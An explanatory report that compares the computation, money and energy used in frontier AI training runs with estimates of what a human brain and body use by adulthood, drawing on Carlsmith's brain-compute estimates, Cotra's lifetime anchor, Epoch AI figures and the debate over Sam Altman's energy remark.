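# Comparing AI training compute with the lifetime learning costs of a human

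## What is being compared, and how large is a frontier training run?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from a computation that runs for months over trillions of words of text, while people get theirs from about two decades of perceiving, talking, schooling and practice. AI researchers often compare the two. The computation a brain performs on its way to adulthood is one guess at how much computation it should take to train an AI as capable as an adult, so researchers use it to forecast when such an AI will arrive. The comparison also matters to employers, because the relative prices of a capable model and a capable adult affect which one they will pay for.

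A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, each with everything the original learned, while a person's education teaches only that person. Spreading a one-time cost over all its later uses is called amortization. A training cost that looks absurdly large next to the cost of one childhood can look small when divided among millions of users.

### From pretraining to inference

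A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and the training run is the computation that sets them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them to the model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly to raise it. Developers track progress with the loss, the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the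 model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model writes a proof or code, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists science problems, coding and good conduct as an assistant among the things models learn at this stage, and notes that the stage does not affect the pretraining loss. Developers call reinforcement learning and some smaller finishing steps "post-training".

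The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model to do work. The parameters normally stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from its prompt. For example, after seeing three completed copies of an unfamiliar form, it can fill in a fourth. Because of this in-context learning, the amount of data a model needs to learn something may be trillions of tokens or half a page, depending on whether pretraining counts.

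The same ambiguity affects sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. An adult who learns a card game in ten minutes has decades of other learning to draw on. Any figure for sample efficiency therefore depends on how much earlier learning it includes.

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Sources differ on details, such as whether to compare the AI with a typical adult or with an expert in each field, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition.

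### Five measures

A model and a person both use computation, energy, data, practice time and money to learn, and the ratio between the two differs for each of these resources. Chips and neurons use different amounts of energy per operation, so the ratio for computation does not carry over to energy. A model's data is mostly text, while a child's is mostly sight, sound and touch. A game-playing program can practice in thousands of simultaneous copies and accumulate centuries of play in a week. Monetary cost depends on wages and chip prices, which have nothing to do with learning. The claim that models learn less efficiently than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure.

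Computation is the most studied measure of AI training. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run's total is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Researchers write these large totals using powers of ten, so 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

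### How much computation a run takes

There are three ways to estimate a run's total, and they differ a lot in reliability.

The best method for estimating training compute requires only the size of the model and the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1e23 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most-used database of training runs, gives the same figure for Llama.

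When a company doesn't disclose the size of its model, it may still be possible to estimate the training compute from the hardware. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at peak speed for 95 days would do about 6.4e25 FLOP. Real runs reach perhaps a third of peak speed, which gives 2.1e25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

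The last resort is to estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose training compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true figure it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error was larger for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which the method put at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to models that reason at length before answering, because the extra computation at inference also raises their scores.

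| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | parameters × tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | leaked hardware details; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | parameters × tokens; high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | speculative; probably 5e25 to 2e26 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | high precision |
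| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | largest run with a public estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 1e26 | company statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | perhaps 3e26 | an outside commenter's guess |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, and the rest came from using more and faster chips. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start a shorter one later, which would overtake it.

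The fivefold trend is a poor guide to 2026, though. Extending it from Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, would put the largest run of December 2026 near 5e27 FLOP, far above any public estimate of a finished run. GPT-5 had already broken the pattern in 2025 by using less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributed this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to reinforcement learning offering similar gains with much less compute. A pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips for months, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for serving users and running experiments.

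In an unusually direct disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, many of them far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The statement covers some models that pushed the frontier forward. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

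Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more, as Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who publishes detailed estimates of undisclosed models, pointed out in the same thread. He worked with 3e26 for Fable 5, and guessed that a bigger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take around 1.5e27. He also halved his estimate of the chip time behind the Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, which suggests that even an informed outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of two.

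Two smaller problems affect all of these numbers. A FLOP can be a 16-bit or an 8-bit operation, and a chip can do at least 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations in the same time, so totals from different sources may not be strictly comparable. Developers also increasingly build one model from another, by continuing an older run or by training a small model on a large one's outputs, and the new model's total can then leave out most of the computation that went into it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not depend on any larger or more expensive model.

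Despite the uncertainty, training compute for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 mostly falls between a few times 1e25 and 5e26 FLOP, a range of about one order of magnitude. Estimates of the brain's computation are much less certain.

### How much text

Most companies no longer disclose how much data they use, so the published figures come mainly from developers that release their models' parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, a large corpus at the time. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion, and Meta reported about 40 trillion, including images, for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, more than a hundred times GPT-3's total.

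Training on more tokens does not always take more computation. Scout uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token, so by the same rule of six its training took about 4e24 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, on more than twice the data. A change in network design alone can therefore raise a model's data use relative to a person's while lowering its relative computation.

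These corpus sizes also leave out reinforcement learning, where the model generates most of its own training material by attempting tasks. Reinforcement learning belongs under practice rather than data.

### How much money

Getting from FLOP to dollars takes a short calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, use this formula:

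cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization in pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $120 million to $560 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $600 million to $2.8 billion.

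The lower ends are probably more accurate for American developers' pretraining, because they could buy the H100, which has faster memory and chip-to-chip links than the H800. Reinforcement learning raises the cost, because its utilization is even lower, at 5 to 20%. As a rough check, the formula gives a cost of at least $43 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP. This is roughly consistent with Amodei's statement that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

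A frontier training run costs between tens of millions and roughly a billion dollars. Electricity is one part of that cost.

### What the final run leaves out

All of these figures describe the final training run that produced the named model. Before that run, the company tests ideas at small scale, carries out larger rehearsals called "derisking runs", generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models.

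The OpenAI figure covers one company in one year, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although both spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did. Across the three companies, total research spending on compute, including the final runs, was between four and ten times the spending on the final runs alone. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a follower can skip experiments that the leaders have already run, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle whether the idea is right.

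The total computation used to develop a model can also rise while the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on research compute, which was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Compute is also only part of what a developer spends. Anthropic projected spending of about $9.7 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown attributes $4.1 billion of that to research compute and $2.7 billion to inference, leaving about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Besides chip time, developers also pay for data that they buy from publishers or commission from experts.

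The right compute total to compare with a person depends on the question. For measuring how much computation turns a blank network into a capable one, the final run is the one to use, because the failed experiments did not train that network's parameters. But those experiments did supply the recipe, so they belong in an estimate of what it costs society to produce an AI worker, just as the full cost of a drug includes research as well as manufacturing.

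AI companies' total spending on compute in 2026 far exceeds the cost of any single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include inference, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, while research and training used the other half, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that split holds in 2026, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research and training compute, and a final training run costing $1 billion would be 4% of that.

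The same gap appears in FLOP. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Half of them, running for a year at 10 to 30% of peak speed, would perform roughly 3e27 to 8e27 FLOP, or 5 to 80 times as many as a final training run of 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP.

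## How much computation does a brain perform on the way to adulthood?

Chip makers publish how many operations per second their chips perform, but brains come with no such specification, and neuroscientists don't agree on what would count as an operation in one. Comparisons between models and people therefore rely on an estimate, usually the one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

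Joe Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to working out how many bricks a bridge would need to do the job of an existing steel one. An engineer can find a number that would be enough, but a better design might need fewer, and the steel bridge doesn't contain any particular number of bricks. Similarly, "a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s" is shorthand for "1e15 FLOP/s should be enough to do what a brain does".

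### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith relies most on an estimate built up from the brain's parts. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. There, a spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron spikes too. Much of learning consists of changes to these weights, which is why people often compare them to a model's parameters.

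The estimate multiplies three numbers:

brain FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e11. Each has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15.

The brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average 10 to 100 spikes per second, as several older estimates assumed, though some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

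Carlsmith's low estimate counts one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high estimate allows 100 FLOP. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP to reproduce a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith leaves some margin above that. With 1e13 arrivals per second at the low end and 1e15 at the high end, the totals are 1e13 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s and 1e15 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

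A computer would also have to calculate when each neuron fires. A simple threshold unit like those in artificial networks, updated 100 times a second, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. For 1e11 neurons, that again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. For learning, several of the experts thought 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike was reasonable. Carlsmith thinks the brain's other signals add little, because they tend to be slow, imprecise or rare. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses 3% as much energy.

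Carlsmith's range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with a median guess of around 1e15, for the type of brain model he considers best supported. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 1e21. Many earlier estimates fall between 1e12 and 1e17, but that agreement is weak evidence, because nearly all of them also multiplied synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that method.

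### Three checks on the count

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in 1988 with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain through about a million fibres. He knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. With one patch per fibre and ten images a second, the retina needs 1e6 × 100 × 10 = 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is up to 100,000 times heavier, so scaling by weight gives up to 1e14 calculations per second.

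Newer estimates for the retina are much higher. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells use about 1e7 to 1e8 FLOP/s for each output cell, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, since nobody has established how small a network could do the same job. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain.

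The visual cortex, which handles later stages of vision, is a less convenient test because nobody knows everything it does. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of some neurons there. But in one study of 307 such neurons in monkeys, the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, which suggests that much of their activity had little to do with the image.

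Physics sets a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ 3e-21, or about 7e21, bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. (Anders Sandberg's published ceiling, from 2016, is about 2e22, because he used less than half as much energy per bit.)

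The brain almost certainly works far below the thermodynamic ceiling of 7e21 bit operations a second. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 7e13 to 7e16 bit operations a second. This is close to the estimate based on the synapse count, although a bit operation and a FLOP are different units.

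Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted it. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain's neurons send each other 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 messages per second. The computers they looked at could pass about 1.7 billion messages per second between the nodes of a network for each trillion FLOP/s they could perform. If the brain had the same balance of communication and arithmetic, it would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. There isn't much reason to think it does, since engineers build computers to a different balance.

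| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | synapses, spikes and FLOP per spike | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina estimate, scaled up | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional | networks that predict retinal spikes, scaled up | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Limit | 20 watts and Landauer's principle | at most about 1e22 |
| Communication | message traffic between neurons | 1e16 to 3e17 |

### From one second to a lifetime

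A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so a billion seconds is just under 32 years. At the central estimate, a brain's total over that time is:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

Stopping at age 18 would give 5.7e23 instead. The choice of age changes the total by less than a factor of two, which is negligible because the estimate of the brain's computation rate spans four orders of magnitude.

Grok 4's training run used about 5e26 FLOP, which is 500 times the computation a brain performs by adulthood if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. The ratio falls to 5 at 1e17 FLOP/s and rises to 50,000 at 1e13 FLOP/s.

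| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 1e9 seconds | GPT-3 (3.1e23) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25) | Grok 4 (5e26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 31 lifetimes | 3,800 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 0.3 | 38 | 500 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 5 |

For some models, whether training took more computation than a childhood depends on the rate assumed for the brain. Llama 3.1 took thousands of times as much if the rate is low, but less than half as much if it is high. Grok 4 took more computation than a lifetime at every rate in Carlsmith's range. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the largest training runs use more computation than a person does in growing up, but not to say how much more.

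By the central figure, a brain's worth of arithmetic would also be cheap. A single Nvidia H800 chip running at full speed would match the brain's rate of computation. At the rental prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 1e24 FLOP would cost between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. But these comparisons leave out memory and the speed at which a machine can move data. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he couldn't store the synaptic weights, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

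### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his figures in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One hypothesis she considered, the lifetime anchor, is that training such a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. She assumed a person takes a billion seconds to reach peak productivity, and got the same 1e24 FLOP.

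She didn't think 1e24 would be enough. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) points out, that is only slightly more than GPT-3's training run, and if human-level AI were so easy, OpenAI should have stumbled on it while working on GPT-3's successor. Cotra moved the requirement up by about three orders of magnitude, to around 1e27, for four reasons:

- Models already train on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and she saw no reason for that to change on the way to a transformative model.
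- A less efficient design raises the cost of training twice over. A model that needs ten times as much computation for each second of experience also tends to have more parameters, and so needs more data. One order of magnitude in running costs becomes about two in training costs.
- People are worse at copying nature's manufacturing than its running costs. In a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, her colleague Paul Christiano found that the human versions took about three to five orders of magnitude more to make, but only one to three more to run. Growing a brain is more like manufacturing.
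- Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces or for the structure of language, which a model would have to acquire through extra computation.

Only the point about data is based on direct measurements of AI systems. Cotra in effect calls the choice of three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrary", and her distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher values.

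She then ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP and discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller discounts for higher values. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a little more than that were enough for a transformative model, some rich company would already have built one. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and, according to Epoch AI's summary of her work, left a median of about 1e28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5% in her overall forecast. She thought it would hold only if a model much smaller than a brain were enough, or if researchers found a way within a few years to train models on far less data.

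Developers have since trained models across most of the range she discounted. Grok 4's training run used half the compute of her unadjusted median of 1e27 FLOP, so up to that scale she can no longer argue that companies could have tried such runs and hadn't. Her numbers also assume the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms would lower them. She started from Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing rate, so his uncertainty carries over to her numbers. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the same thousandfold shift gives 1e25 FLOP, which GPT-4 passed in 2023. If it runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the shift gives 1e29 FLOP, about 200 times Grok 4's run.

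### Is a synaptic event worth one operation?

These lifetime figures all depend on how much computation it takes to simulate a spike arriving at a synapse. One FLOP is a reasonable minimum for a simple model. Artificial networks use about two FLOPs per connection, but the numbers they multiply are more like firing rates, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough.

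A bigger worry is that his count includes no computation for a synapse when no spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s before the simulation adds any further detail. At 1e18 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training run would equal half a lifetime of brain computation.

Neurons may also do more than add up their inputs. Their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce spikes of their own and combine inputs in complicated ways. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, argued that this can't add much computation, because dendrites branch like a tree. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold function that takes 10, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold function, raises the total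 to 1,120. A tree can't have more branches than inputs, so the increase can't exceed a factor of about 11. The argument is weaker when applied to Carlsmith's estimates, though, because he counts spikes and not time steps. If a computer had to recalculate a few hundred branches every millisecond, it could need hundreds of times as much computation as his low estimate.

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who circulated their results in 2020 and published them in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They took a detailed simulation of one type of neuron from the cortex, fed random signals into its 1,278 synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. In the 2020 version, this took a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. Carlsmith's estimate of its cost is:

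- first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps
- the other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million
- total: about 10 million steps per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s

At 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, 1e11 neurons would perform 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. A lifetime would then take 2e30 FLOP, and Grok 4's training run would equal about three days of one brain's activity. The simulated neuron's complexity came mostly from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. Without its effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron.

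Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that the brain needs 2e21 FLOP/s. The researchers described the size of their network as an upper limit, and a more thorough search might find a smaller one. They were also imitating another simulation, to a precision that the brain may not need. Most importantly, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though we can't use the hurricane to do that much computation. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a single neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano was very skeptical that a neuron could do this.

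Computer chips show how large the error could be. Nvidia's V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. A neuroscientist who didn't know how it worked and counted one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate that matching it took 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of about 1e14. If the brain figure of 2e21 were too high by the same factor, the correct figure would be 1e16, which is inside Carlsmith's range.

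But engineers design chips so that the messy physics inside a transistor doesn't affect the result, and evolution had no reason to do that. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, argued that evolution works by adding complexity, which would make it riskier to ignore biological detail. However, recordings show that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so a computer might be able to treat many neurons as one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger on the whole, though he warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field in general.

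Simulating an animal with a much smaller brain might show how much detail matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across many situations. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Stephen Larson, who works on one such simulation, told Carlsmith that a successful one would let researchers remove details step by step to see which are unnecessary.

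## Does raising a person take more energy than training a model?

On 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an interview to Anant Goenka of The Indian Express while in New Delhi for an AI summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Goenka asked about a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges. Altman said the true figure was far lower. He then complained that people talk about the energy used to train a model but forget that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which he said takes 20 years of life and all the food a person eats before getting smart.

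*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also counted the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who had to learn to escape predators and work out science before any of his listeners could exist. He thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. To him, the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and on that measure, "probably, AI has already caught up". He also called concern about AI's total energy use fair, and wanted a quick move to nuclear, wind or solar power.

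Some critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, said he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. Matteo Wong, a staff writer at The Atlantic, made the same objection in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). He also argued that a brain uses much less energy than even an efficient model on a simple question, and that people worry about AI because of its effect on the climate, which our ancestors' meals did not cause. Landymore argued in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* that the energy people use at least keeps them fed and warm, and asked why AI companies don't publish their energy bills if their products are so efficient.

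Vembu's objection is moral, and no measurement will settle it. The other objections depend partly on how much energy it takes to raise a person and to train a model, and the figure for a person depends on what counts as part of raising one.

### A childhood in megawatt-hours

The narrowest estimate counts only the brain, which uses 20 watts. Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, that comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, instead counts the whole body's power use of about 100 watts, because the entire body may be involved in gathering the information we learn from. That gives 17.5 MWh, which is a little high, since small children eat less than adults.

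Altman mentioned food, which takes more energy to produce than it contains. Fertilizer production, tractors, processing, trucks, refrigerators and stoves all use fuel or electricity. The ratio of energy used to energy eaten varies a lot with diet and with how much kitchen energy is counted, so I'd treat any single value as an assumption. At ten units of energy for each unit eaten, 20 years of food takes about 175 MWh.

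The broadest estimate for one person counts a full share of national energy use, including the factories, freight and heating that support a childhood. Epoch AI uses US consumption of 94e15 BTU a year and a population of 340 million, which gives 81 MWh per person per year, or about 1,600 MWh over 20 years. The figure would be far lower in most countries. An Indian resident's carbon emissions are about an eighth of an American's, and if energy use differs by the same factor, an Indian childhood takes about 200 MWh.

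### The electricity for a training run

Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh of electricity, according to earlier work cited in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024). For GPT-4, *How much energy does AI actually consume?* (Clark, 2025) gives over 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 50,000 MWh, and Astral Codex Ten gives about the same. Neither figure was disclosed by OpenAI, but the leaked hardware details allow a rough check. At 400 watts each, 25,000 A100 chips running for 95 days would use about 42 GWh, including the allowances for cooling and other equipment that Epoch AI uses for Grok 4.

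The Grok 4 estimate shows how such figures come about. Epoch AI starts from 246 million hours of H100 chip time, at a maximum of 700 watts per chip. It multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware in the servers, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about 0.75 because chips in training draw less than their maximum:

246 million hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The energy estimate for Grok 4 uses chip hours taken from xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so it could be well off. Dividing it by Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP gives an energy per FLOP that can be used to estimate the energy of 2026 training runs. A run of 1e26 FLOP, the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, would take about 60 GWh. A run of 3e26 FLOP, an outside guess for Claude Fable 5, would take about 190 GWh. Newer chips do more work per joule, so both figures are probably too high.

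The table gives the number of 20-year upbringings that would use as much energy as each training run.

| What counts | MWh per upbringing | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3.5 | 370 | 14,000 | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 17.5 | 73 | 2,900 | 18,000 |
| Food production (assuming a factor of 10) | 175 | 7 | 290 | 1,800 |
| Full share of US energy use | 1,600 | 0.8 | 31 | 190 |

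By the broadest measure, training GPT-3 took less energy than raising one person, but every frontier run since has taken far more. The last row also understates the models' relative energy use, because it compares their electricity with a national total that includes raw fuel. Colossus, the data center that trained Grok 4, ran mainly on gas turbines. If they turned 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, the run burned about 775 GWh of fuel, the equivalent of 480 American childhoods.

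The gap is much wider in energy than in computation. At 1e15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training took 500 times the computation of a human lifetime, yet it took 88,000 times the energy of a growing brain. On that estimate a brain spends about 2e-14 joules per operation, while Grok 4's run spent about 2.2e-12, or 110 times as much. (The rest of the difference comes from counting 20 years here and a billion seconds there.)

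Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life uses about as much energy (22 MWh) as training a model with 10 billion parameters. That is a small model by current standards, and the comparison also depends on how much text the model is trained on. Assuming six operations per parameter per token and Grok 4's energy per operation, training a model of that size would take about 11 MWh on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and about 560 MWh on Llama 3.1's 15 trillion, as much as 25 people use in their first 25 years.

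What should be counted to support Altman's remark depends on what he meant. If he meant only that growing up takes a lot of energy, counting a person's food is enough. If he meant that it takes as much energy as training a frontier model, nothing in one person's life is enough, and the 100 billion ancestors have to be counted too. At 100 watts each and an average life of, say, 30 years, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, or as much as some eight million Grok 4 training runs. Whether to include them in a person's total is disputed, especially since models learn from what those people wrote.

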